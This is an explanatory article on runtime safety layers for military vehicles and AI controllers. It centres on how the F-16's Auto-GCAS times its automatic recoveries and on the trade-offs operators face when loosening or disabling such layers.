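# Nuisance activations and the pressure to disable runtime safety layers in military autonomy

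## What a runtime safety layer does and what counts as a nuisance

A runtime safety layer monitors a vehicle while it operates and takes over the controls when the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit. The rest of the time, a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or an AI agent controls it. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and they have applied it to cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots. The best-known military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

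A runtime safety layer protects only while it is on. Operators can often weaken it or turn it off, and every takeover at a bad moment gives them a reason to. In military flying, an unwanted pull-up may spoil an attack or throw an aircraft out of formation. The strength of this pressure, and how much protection remains under it, depend first on how the layer works.

### The parts and one control cycle

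*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard design. The primary controller, human or machine, proposes a command, such as more throttle or a steeper bank. A monitor compares the vehicle's state with its safety limits. A backup controller has a simple alternative ready, such as full braking or a climb, and a switching rule determines which command reaches the brakes, engine or control surfaces. The design predates the current interest in AI. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

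The layer repeats its check every cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second in the tutorial's example of a vehicle heading for an obstacle and one second in its example of a spacecraft manoeuvring near another. In each cycle, sensors measure the present state, such as position and speed, and the primary controller proposes a command. The layer computes where the vehicle would be one cycle later if it followed that command, and checks whether the backup could still keep it safe from there. If so, the layer passes the command through unaltered. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command instead.

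Engineers can build the check in two ways. They can calculate the rescuable states in advance, so the layer only has to test whether the next state is one of them. For a complicated vehicle, this calculation is hard and often yields a set of states that is much too small. Alternatively, the layer can simulate the backup manoeuvre every cycle, as Auto-GCAS does, and check whether the predicted path stays within limits. This copes better with a changing environment, but it relies on a forecast, and small errors in the sensors or the model matter more as the manoeuvre gets longer.

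### Why the layer has to act early

Hobbs and colleagues use the term "constraint set" for the states that currently break no limit. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

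Suppose the backup is full braking, which slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. A car moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. That is 25 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 100 metres at 40 metres per second, because doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The highest safe speed at a distance d from the wall is therefore √(2ad), which is about 11 km/h at two feet.

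Suppose the car is travelling at a steady 20 metres per second, 27.5 metres from the wall, and the safety layer runs every tenth of a second. The car needs 25 metres to stop. After one more cycle at this speed it would be 25.5 metres away, so the layer allows the driver's command. Another cycle would bring it to 23.5 metres, which is too close, so the layer brakes at 25.5 metres and the car stops half a metre from the wall. If the layer had waited until the car was 10 metres away, the car would have hit the wall at about 56 km/h, even with the brakes working perfectly.

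A runtime safety layer always intervenes before anything has gone wrong, so a necessary intervention looks much like an unnecessary one to the operator. This similarity causes much of the trouble with these systems.

The safe set also depends on the backup. A backup that could swerve as well as brake would have a larger one. Engineers rarely know the set's exact boundary. If they are unsure of the road and assume the brakes will slow the vehicle by only 5 metres per second every second, the layer will require 40 metres of stopping distance at 72 km/h. On a dry road, 15 of those metres are safe but still forbidden, and this excess is the layer's conservatism. Some of it comes from buffers that designers add on purpose, and some from the mathematics used to certify the region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from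 Design-Time Identification*, make the general point that the primary controller in a Simplex design can operate freely only within the region that engineers have managed to certify for the backup.

A safety layer also needs a rule for returning control. An unlatched layer returns it as soon as the safety check succeeds again. This keeps each interruption short, but near the safety boundary it can make the vehicle stutter (brake, release, brake), which wears out machinery and unsettles passengers. A latched layer keeps control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a stable attitude or a human's approval. Latching prevents the stutter, but a wrong activation then takes control away for the whole latched period. Some newer layers avoid the hard switch by blending their command with the one they would otherwise override.

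### Why armed forces want a layer around AI

The check does not depend on how the primary controller works. If the vehicle starts in the safe set, and every command the check allows leads to another state in that set, the backup remains available whatever the primary controller proposes next. This proof is for a mathematical model of the vehicle, so it holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the model matches it.

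Armed forces value a runtime safety layer because they cannot fully verify a neural-network controller before it flies. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) report that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, a safety study for a proposed AI wingman flight. Mathematical proof cannot yet replace that testing, because formal methods for neural networks still handle only small state spaces and short time horizons, according to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026). With a runtime layer, the most demanding verification applies to the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are much simpler than the neural network.

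The US Air Force has tested a runtime safety layer in flight on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at its Test Pilot School. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits and, when it nears any of them, disconnect the experimental controller, steady the aircraft and hand it to a human safety pilot. With this protection in place, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could revise an AI agent and fly it again within hours.

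Military autonomy is moving from test flights to operational plans. The Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to Stassis (2026) in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) reported in November that uncrewed combat aircraft had already flown in formation and practised air combat beyond visual range under the control of autonomy software.

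The same argument makes turning off the layer more serious with an unverified controller than with a human pilot, who is still trained to fly without a collision-avoidance system. A commander who turns off the layer around an unverified controller also discards much of the evidence that justified flying it. Hobbs and colleagues warn in their tutorial against relying on the layer that heavily. They intend it to add to confidence in the primary controller, and some of that confidence has to come from elsewhere.

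### Three complaints that sound alike

"It took over when it shouldn't have" can describe quite different events. In a hypothetical case, an army truck with the braking layer from the example above is travelling at 20 metres per second.

In one case the sensor mistakes a cloud of steam for a wall, and the truck brakes hard on an empty road. This is a false activation because no danger was imminent. The usual causes are a bad measurement, a bad map or a bad prediction.

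In another case the wall is real and the road is dry, but the layer assumes a wet road and brakes 40 metres from the wall, when an alert driver would have braked at 30. This is a premature activation. The aware-operator standard comes from Auto-GCAS, whose developers counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began only after an aware pilot would have acted.

Finally, suppose the truck is under fire and the driver means to ram a light barrier. The layer correctly detects the barrier and brakes at the last possible moment, as its designers intended. The truck stops in the middle of the ambush, and the mission fails.

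A nuisance activation is a false or premature activation of the safety layer. An activation that is correct but harmful is not a nuisance in this sense, though a driver who experiences one in an ambush has a stronger motive than anyone to remove the layer.

Usage varies elsewhere. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists "false" and "nuisance" alerts as two kinds of event. Its guidance on cockpit warnings, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), cautions that frequent alerts of either kind add to the crew's workload and reduce its confidence in the alerting system, so the crew may ignore a real alert. The rule text in FAA (2022) requires designers to prevent any alert that is "inappropriate or unnecessary". These provisions concern alerts, which a crew can disregard, but a safety layer moves the controls, so its errors affect the vehicle's motion as well as the crew's attention.

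The three complaints need different fixes. Better sensors and maps reduce false activations, and a more accurate safe set or a later threshold reduces premature ones. Neither helps the driver in the ambush. A later threshold would only stop the truck slightly closer to the barrier. If the threshold were so late that the truck couldn't stop in time, the layer would no longer prevent collisions with walls either.

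A better backup might help there, or a human decision that the mission is worth risking the vehicle. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, observe that fail-safe manoeuvres often sacrifice the task for safety. Most layers protect the platform without considering its mission, a gap that the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework* aims to fill. Some designers provide a backup that can continue the mission. The spacecraft paper by Hobbs and colleagues calls this a "reversionary" design, and calls one that only prevents a specific accident a "recovery" design.

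That paper also includes a small example of a safety limit conflicting with a mission requirement in orbit. A neural network had to keep a satellite's sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the Sun came too close to the target direction for the satellite to meet both requirements. The network kept the sensor away from the Sun and missed the pointing requirement. It made that choice without a safety layer, but a layer enforcing the Sun limit would have had to do the same, and changing its threshold could not have satisfied both requirements.

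Conservatism and premature activation are also easy to confuse. The spacecraft paper explains "conservative" as "intervening when not strictly necessary", but that describes the effect of conservatism, which is itself a property of the limits. Whether anyone notices it depends on how close to the limits the operator goes. If a layer requires braking at 40 metres, a cautious driver who always brakes at 50 will never trigger it, while one who has to drive hard will trigger it often.

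The aware-operator standard is hard to apply to an AI controller, because there may be no operator whose timing could be used for comparison. The tutorial suggests measures that don't require an operator: how much of the time the backup is in control, how much it changes the command, how close to the boundary it acts, and how large the safe set is.

The opposite error is a missed detection, in which danger is imminent and the layer fails to intervene. With given sensors, designers who want fewer missed detections generally have to accept more false activations, and they choose the balance according to the harm each error does. Lift doors should almost never close on a person, and people can take the stairs if the doors fail to shut, so false alarms there are tolerable. The developers of Auto-GCAS gave unusual weight to avoiding false alarms and kept the acceptable rate very low.

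### From a softer setting to no layer at all

People weaken a layer in several ways, which run roughly from mild to severe:

1. They select a reduced-protection mode that the designers supplied, with smaller buffers. Auto-GCAS has one for low flying.
2. They widen a threshold, changing a setting so that the layer intervenes later or less often.
3. They inhibit the layer in certain conditions, such as a phase of flight, and leave it active in the rest.
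4. They switch it off entirely, though it stays installed.
5. They field the vehicle without the layer, under a waiver from whoever required it.

Widening a threshold is harmless as long as it only uses up spare margin, but past the true edge of the safe set it quickly becomes dangerous. If somebody sets the example car's layer to assume a deceleration of 9 m/s² when the brakes deliver 8, the car will start braking at about 22 metres instead of 25 and hit the wall at 24 km/h. The dashboard doesn't show when the spare margin has run out.

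Inhibition, switch-off and a waiver determine whether the layer acts at all. They reduce its availability on demand, which is the probability that it is on and working when danger arises. The order of the list is only approximate, because an inhibition that covers every attack run may remove more protection than a ten-minute switch-off in quiet airspace.

Not every entry on the list is a misuse, because designers build in many inhibitions from the start as interlocks for situations where the backup manoeuvre would itself be dangerous. For example, the Auto-GCAS requirements rule out automatic recoveries during aerial refuelling and landing. They also include an off switch. The switch lets pilots remove the protection, but the tutorial reports that being able to turn the system off was an important reason why they trusted it.

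The nearest official parallel to waiving a runtime safety layer is waiving a review by senior officials. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the system and the expected duration.

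## How Auto-GCAS decides when to take control

In controlled flight into terrain, a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. Before Auto-GCAS, engineers put six different warning systems on the F-16 over the years, but the rate of these accidents per flight hour did not change, Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the laboratory, told Air Force Magazine.

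Warnings cannot help an unconscious pilot, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to tune out the warnings or turn the warning systems off because so many were false. The developers of Auto-GCAS concluded that a computer would have to fly the recovery and start it so late that no alert pilot would object.

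### Preventing collisions ranks last

The developers worked from three ranked requirements. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues) lists them in order of priority as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collision". When two conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence.

The requirement to do no harm applies first to the recovery manoeuvre. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) breaks it into rules: the manoeuvre must not injure the pilot or damage the airframe, must not push the aircraft into uncontrollable flight, and must leave the pilot able to intervene. A pull-up that stalls the wing fails this requirement, however well it is timed.

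Acting on bad information can also do harm. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions of the technology, describes a system that inhibits itself when it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because wrong readings could cause it to fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. The bans on automatic recoveries during refuelling and landing likewise keep the system from acting when a recovery could be dangerous.

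Avoiding other aircraft is harder, because a pull-up that clears a hill could cause a collision with a wingman. The laboratory built a companion system to prevent collisions between aircraft, which can choose from nine manoeuvres. It then began combining the two systems so that avoiding one kind of collision would not cause the other.

"Do not impede", which some engineers call "do not interfere", means the system stays passive until a collision is imminent. It may start a recovery only after an alert pilot would have acted, and it returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

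Auto-GCAS prevents collisions only as far as these two requirements allow. This order is practical because pilots had already shown that they would turn off equipment that bothered them. A system that saves every doomed aircraft in testing but spoils an attack run every week could therefore save fewer lives in service than one that occasionally fails to prevent a crash. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb and colleagues, 2011), the developers' own account, also ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. Avoiding harm ranks higher still because a safety layer that can crash a healthy aircraft endangers flights that were never at risk.

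Auto-GCAS does nothing if it cannot establish that the danger is real or that its manoeuvre would help, so some pilots who needed it may die. The developers expected nuisance activations to lead to more deaths than these missed detections, but their evidence came mostly from warning systems. They could not know in advance how squadron pilots would treat a system that moved the controls.

### From predicted path to pull-up

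Auto-GCAS repeats the following sequence throughout a flight, as Niedober and colleagues and Burns describe it:

1. It uses GPS and inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before take-off.
2. It simulates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It scans the nearby terrain on the map and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points.
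4. It compares the simulated path with the profile, adding buffers for errors in the map, the sensors and the simulation.
5. If the path would touch the buffered terrain, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

Auto-GCAS decides when to take control by simulating whether a recovery would still work, not by where the aircraft is heading. A pilot making an attack can therefore fly straight at a mountainside for many seconds without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear the ridge.

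The simulation therefore has to match the aircraft's condition on that flight. Mark Skoog, who directed the Air Force's tests, explained in *F-16 Reference* that the model tracks the fuel burned and accounts for the weapons on board and the system's own processing delays. A jet loaded with bombs recovers differently from an empty one, and a system that ignored the difference would pull up too late when the jet was loaded or too early when it was empty.

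Reducing the terrain to a profile saves computation but loses some accuracy. Because the profile keeps only the highest points, the system can treat a peak off to one side of the scanned area as though it lay directly ahead. This error leads to early activations rather than late ones, so engineers have a reason to keep the scanned area narrow.

Auto-GCAS on fighters has only one escape manoeuvre, which works because fighters climb very well. Transport and light aircraft climb less well but fly more slowly and can turn tightly, so the FAA project's designs for them add climbing turns to the left and right. The software then predicts three paths and can wait as long as one of them is clear. With only the pull-up, the software must act when that manoeuvre is about to stop working, even if the pilot was planning to turn away down a valley.

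The F-22 uses a simpler system. Its programme office kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude, according to Air Force Magazine. A preset altitude requires no map, but it cannot adjust to the height of the terrain below.

### Where the 1.5 seconds came from

The engineers had to find out how early a recovery could begin before pilots considered it a nuisance. Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by the aircraft's height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team used time instead and measured it in flight.

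The US Air Force had run out of money for the project by 1996, so the team sought partners abroad and Sweden joined. Niedober and colleagues date the nuisance flights to 1997, but the report they cite for the criterion is from 1996, so the mid-1990s is the safest date.

Pilots flew toward terrain at many dive and bank angles and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had felt at that moment, which helped the engineers identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

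The engineers found that pilots would accept a recovery if it was "aggressive" and "timely". An aggressive recovery used a large part of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle pull-up has to begin early, so a pilot who could have waited and pulled harder will regard it as unnecessary. A timely recovery began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive recovery would just clear the ground.

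Time available is the number of seconds left before the last moment when a recovery could still avoid the ground. An activation counts as premature, and therefore a nuisance, if the time available is more than 1.5 seconds. The developers call this 1.5-second limit the nuisance budget.

The 1.5 seconds in the criterion end at the last possible recovery, which comes well before impact. Air Force Magazine mistakenly describes them as time from impact. In a steep, fast dive, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact may already be unable to recover.

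Altunkaya and Ozkol state a stricter version of the criterion in mathematical form. If h(t) is the aircraft's altitude during the recovery, h_terrain(t) the height of the ground beneath it and h_buffer the required clearance, a nuisance-free recovery satisfies

min over t of |h(t) − h_terrain(t)| = h_buffer

while at least one control command, such as the pitch rate, stays at its maximum allowed value until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground. The aircraft must come down exactly to the buffer. If it clears the buffer with room to spare, the recovery began too early or the buffer was not the real limit. This is a useful target for an algorithm, but it leaves no tolerance for a pilot's judgement, whereas the flight study found a tolerance of 1.5 seconds.

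The study also showed that better warnings could not have solved the problem, because an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react and consistently begin a proper recovery. A useful warning therefore has to come at least two seconds before the last moment for recovery, when the pilot still considers it a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning system for this purpose. An automatic recovery can start later because it doesn't have to allow for human reaction time.

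It is less certain that the 1.5-second figure applies beyond the test flights. The pilots were diving at hills they knew about in a planned test, and they chose when to pull up with nothing else at stake. A pilot trying to hold a gunsight on a target might tolerate a smaller margin and resent a recovery that the test pilots would have accepted. Niedober and colleagues also hold that 1.5 seconds applies to all aircraft, because the last possible recovery already accounts for differences in performance. This is plausible for fighters, but more of a guess for a heavy transport with passengers on board. The claim will soon matter for more fighters, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

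### A worked dive

Suppose an F-16 is in a wings-level, 30-degree dive over flat ground at 250 metres per second (900 km/h). It descends 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres every second.

In a 5 g pull, roughly 1 g offsets gravity and the other 4 g bend the flight path upward. With g = 9.81 m/s², the path is an arc of a circle with radius

r = v² / (4g) = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 metres.

Before it levels out, the aircraft loses a height of

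r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 metres.

A pull-up must begin at least 213 metres above the ground to avoid a crash, so at that height the time available is zero. One and a half seconds earlier, the aircraft, descending at 125 metres per second, was 1.5 × 125 ≈ 188 metres higher, at 401 metres. An alert pilot will consider a recovery that begins above 401 metres premature, so Auto-GCAS must begin it within the 188 metres between those two heights to avoid both a crash and a nuisance activation.

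Every allowance for error has to fit inside that window. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the map may be 20 metres too low, the true speed 2 per cent higher than measured and the true dive angle one degree steeper. The aircraft might also achieve 4.5 g instead of 5, and the system might respond 0.2 seconds late. Each error raises the height at which the recovery really needs to start:

| Possible error | Extra height needed |
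|---|---|
| Map 20 m too low | 20 m |
| Speed 2 per cent higher | 9 m |
| Dive one degree steeper | 14 m |
| Pull of 4.5 g instead of 5 g | 30 m |
| Response 0.2 s late | 25 m |
| Total | 98 m |

To stay safe even if all these errors occur together, the system must activate at about 311 metres, when nearly 0.8 seconds still appear to be available. If none of them occurs, the aircraft clears the ground by 98 metres more than it needed to. This extra margin is conservative in the sense used earlier, but it fits within the nuisance budget, so the pilot should not object to it.

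The real system has a similar margin. Burns said the team designed it to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available, which in this dive means heights of about 245 to 313 metres. That leaves at least 0.7 seconds between the earliest planned activation and the point where pilots would begin to complain.

If the possible errors were twice as large, covering them would take 196 metres, and no activation height would be both safe in the worst case and free of nuisance activations. Given how the requirements are ranked, the designers would keep the activation late and accept a small chance of hitting the ground. Better maps and sensors would therefore help such a system more than a better choice of threshold.

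The calculation holds the aircraft's speed constant and treats the ground as flat and the arc as part of a circle. The real arc is not exactly circular, because gravity opposes the pull slightly less in a dive than in level flight, but allowing for this reduces the height loss only from 213 to about 210 metres.

The roll matters much more, because an aircraft in a steep bank must first roll level, and the 5 g takes time to build up. If this took one second, the whole window would move up about 125 metres, to between 338 and 526 metres. It would still be 188 metres wide, because the criterion is measured back from the last possible start of the complete recovery.

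The example also treats 5 g as the aircraft's full performance, but an F-16 can turn at nearly 9 g. A 9 g pull in the same dive would lose only about 107 metres. If a pilot judged the timing by that pull, the premature zone would begin at about 294 metres, and a 5 g system would have 81 metres left for its errors. The designers' margin therefore depends a good deal on which recovery the alert pilot has in mind.

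### Why height was the wrong measure

The same formulas show what happens if a system pulls up at a fixed height. The table gives the results of a 400-metre trigger for three dives at 250 metres per second. That height is almost exactly right for the 30-degree dive.

| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull | Nuisance-free window | Pull-up triggered at 400 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 24–89 m | 8.7 seconds available: far too early |
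| 30° | 213 m | 213–401 m | 1.5 seconds available: just acceptable |
| 60° | 796 m | 796–1,121 m | Too late: the aircraft hits the ground |

No fixed trigger height works for all three. One high enough for the steep dive would fire constantly during ordinary low flying, and one low enough for the shallow dive would fire too late in the steep one. The height lost in a pull-up also grows with the square of the aircraft's speed. A threshold in seconds accounts for both dive angle and speed, so a single value can work across the whole range of flight.

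Measuring in time does not remove every difficulty with shallow dives. In the 10-degree dive, the aircraft loses only 65 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so a 40-metre allowance for map error uses up 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds in the 30-degree dive. At 5 degrees, the aircraft loses about 33 metres in 1.5 seconds, which is less than the allowance. An aircraft flying low over hills spends much of its time at such shallow angles to the ground.

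### What the pilot can see and change

This is a good reason for the system to have more than one setting. Auto-GCAS uses its normal buffers in "norm", the everyday mode, and smaller ones in "min", the reduced-protection mode for low flying. If the smaller setting took 20 metres off the buffer, the recovery would begin about half a second later in the 10-degree dive. The pilot gets fewer interruptions but depends more on the map and the sensors being right.

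The head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot, shows when a recovery is approaching. Two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, move toward each other as the aircraft nears the activation point and meet when the system is about to take over. An audible warning also sounds. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that test pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system.

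Lyons and colleagues were wary of the chevrons because they also show precisely how much closer to the ground the pilot can go. A pilot in a hard manoeuvring fight might use them to take risks they would previously have ruled out. More broadly, Lyons and colleagues suggest that pilots who trust Auto-GCAS too much could treat it as a combat tool.

During a recovery, the pilot can override Auto-GCAS or, if conscious, pull back on the stick to add to its 5 g. The first pilot Auto-GCAS saved added to the pull in this way in November 2014, reaching 7 g to come out of a strafing attack. In the worked dive, a 7 g pull would lose about 142 metres of altitude instead of 213. The pilot can also switch the system off, though designers still argue about the merits of that option.

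Self-inhibition differs from all of these because the pilot does not choose it. If the software detects that its orientation data is unreliable, it stops protecting the aircraft, possibly in the cloud or darkness where the pilot is most likely to become disoriented.

### The saves and the 98 per cent

The best-documented rescue took place over Arizona in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a student pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude" and then "pull up". The instructor, watching from another jet, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, Auto-GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

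The student woke up during the manoeuvre and added to the pull. Research cited by Altunkaya and Ozkol puts total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds. At the rate it was falling, the aircraft would have hit the ground in less than ten, so no warning system could have helped, whatever its threshold.

Auto-GCAS entered service on the F-16 in autumn 2014 and had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division put the total at no fewer than 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report that Israel will soon install the system on its F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

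The F-16 record has already passed an earlier projection, cited by Altunkaya and Ozkol, of 11 aircraft and nine pilots saved over the rest of the F-16's operational life. Each save involves a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but in a case like the student's there is little doubt. The record is strong evidence that the system can work when a pilot is helpless. It is not evidence about nuisance activations, because it leaves out unnecessary recoveries.

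The other number that people often quote, 98 per cent, is the share of past accidents that engineers judged Auto-GCAS could have prevented had the aircraft carried it. Niedober and colleagues write that tests show the system preventing a collision in 98 per cent of all cases, which readers could mistake for the probability that it will work in the next emergency. Lyons and colleagues write more carefully that its designers meant it to prevent up to 98 per cent of "historical incidents".

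The number of saves cannot confirm that figure, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of dives in which Auto-GCAS failed or was off. Future accidents may also differ from past ones. The pilots in the historical cases had no automatic recovery system, and Lyons and colleagues point out that the design assumes pilots will fly the same way once they have one.

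## Why most activations are false when the danger is rare

Suppose a safety layer detects 98 per cent of real dangers and activates falsely on one safe sortie in 1,000. If danger arises on one sortie in 100,000, about 99 of every 100 activations will be false. Safe sorties are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a low error rate produces far more false activations than real ones. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Auto-GCAS, but any layer that guards against a rare accident has the same problem.

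### One threshold, two errors

A monitor reduces its data to some measure of danger, such as the clearance in Auto-GCAS's simulated recovery. Errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction make this measure inexact, so a few safe flights look dangerous and a few dangerous ones look safe. Adjusting the threshold to reduce false activations therefore increases missed detections, and vice versa.

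Over 10 million sorties with the numbers above, danger arises 100 times. The layer catches 98 of these dangers and misses two. It also activates falsely on about 10,000 of the safe sorties, so 98 of its 10,098 activations are true, or just under 1 per cent. In general, if p is the probability of danger, D the share of dangers detected and F the share of safe sorties with a false activation, then

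share of activations that are true = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Perfect detection would barely raise the share of activations that are true, because it would add only two true activations to the 98. Lowering the false activation rate would help far more. For half of all activations to be true, false activations must be about as rare as the danger itself, or roughly 1 in 100,000 sorties.

Widening the threshold that far would greatly reduce the detection rate. The table assumes that the measure of danger follows one bell curve on safe sorties and another of equal width on dangerous ones. The curves are spaced so that the second row matches the example's error rates.

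| False activations per safe sortie | Dangers detected | Activations that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81% | 45% |

Reaching the last row by moving the threshold alone means missing 19 dangers in every 100 instead of two.

Pilots may see few false activations even when most activations are false. At one false activation per 1,000 sorties, a pilot who flies 200 sorties a year gets one every five years. A squadron of 20 such pilots gets four a year but meets a real danger only once every 25 years on average. The squadron therefore learns about the layer mostly from false activations in its own flying, which affects how much its pilots trust the layer.

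### When a false activation is worth risking

A layer that is usually wrong may still have the right threshold, because a missed danger can cost an aircraft and its pilot, while a false activation may cost only a spoiled training run. The layer should intervene when the expected cost of holding back exceeds the expected cost of acting:

P(danger | evidence) × cost of a miss > P(safe | evidence) × cost of a false activation.

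Bayes' rule turns this into a test of the evidence:

P(evidence | danger) / P(evidence | safe) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false activation / cost of a miss).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on a dangerous sortie than on a safe one. The rule assumes that a correct activation always succeeds and has no downside.

If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false activation and danger arises on one sortie in 100,000, the layer should act once the likelihood ratio exceeds about 10. The probability of danger at that threshold is still only about 1 in 10,000, but acting is worthwhile because the possible loss is so large.

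Combat changes both terms on the right side. A pilot turning hard to evade a missile could lose the aircraft if the layer needlessly rolls the wings level and pulls up. This makes a false activation more harmful, which is a reason to widen the threshold. But flying low also makes a collision with the ground more likely, which is a reason not to widen it.

The next table covers a hypothetical case in which a false activation in combat has a 1 per cent chance of causing the loss of the aircraft, and danger is ten times as likely at low level. The last two columns use the same bell curves as before.

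| Type of flying | Probability of danger | Cost of false activation / cost of miss | Likelihood ratio required | False activations | Dangers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at altitude | 1 in 100,000 | 1/10,000 | 10 | 1 in 800 | 98% |
| Low-level training | 1 in 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 99.5% |
| Combat at altitude | 1 in 100,000 | 1/100 | 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 89% |
| Low-level combat | 1 in 10,000 | 1/100 | 100 | 1 in 3,800 | 95% |

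On these numbers, a commander can reasonably widen the threshold for combat. The best setting for low-level combat detects 95 per cent of dangers, compared with 99.5 per cent for low-level training, but it interrupts far fewer evasive turns.

A measure called the risk ratio shows that the case for switching the layer off is much weaker. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) adapts the measure from airliner collision avoidance and defines it as the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A value below one means the system makes flying safer. The risk with the system includes collisions it causes as well as those it fails to prevent, and it can also include aircraft lost to the enemy because of a false activation.

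Suppose the layer is used on 10 million combat sorties at altitude, at its original setting of one false activation per 1,000 sorties. It misses two of the 100 dangers, and its 10,000 false activations cause the loss of another 100 aircraft. The risk ratio is 102/100, so the pilots would be marginally better off without it. With the wider threshold from the table, the layer misses 11 dangers and causes about five losses, for a ratio of about 0.16. A pilot who has only an on-off switch may therefore have good reason to turn off a layer that would be well worth keeping at a different setting.

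At low level, even the original setting prevents more losses than it causes. There are now 1,000 dangers, of which the layer misses 20, and false activations still cause 100 losses, so the ratio is 0.12. But false activations may also be more common near the ground, and if they were ten times as common, the ratio would return to 1.02.

The 1 per cent is the weak point in this reasoning, because nobody can measure it in peacetime and a pilot who has just lost a target to a false pull-up will probably overestimate it. The rule is still useful for testing a request to loosen the safety layer, because whoever makes the request has to explain which term has changed and by how much.

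### Combining independent channels

Better evidence can reduce both missed dangers and false activations. One way to get it is to give the layer several independent channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and have them vote. Suppose each channel misses 1 per cent of dangers and activates falsely on 1 per cent of safe sorties.

| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False activations |
|---|---|---|
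| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two: either channel can activate the layer | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-three: two channels must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

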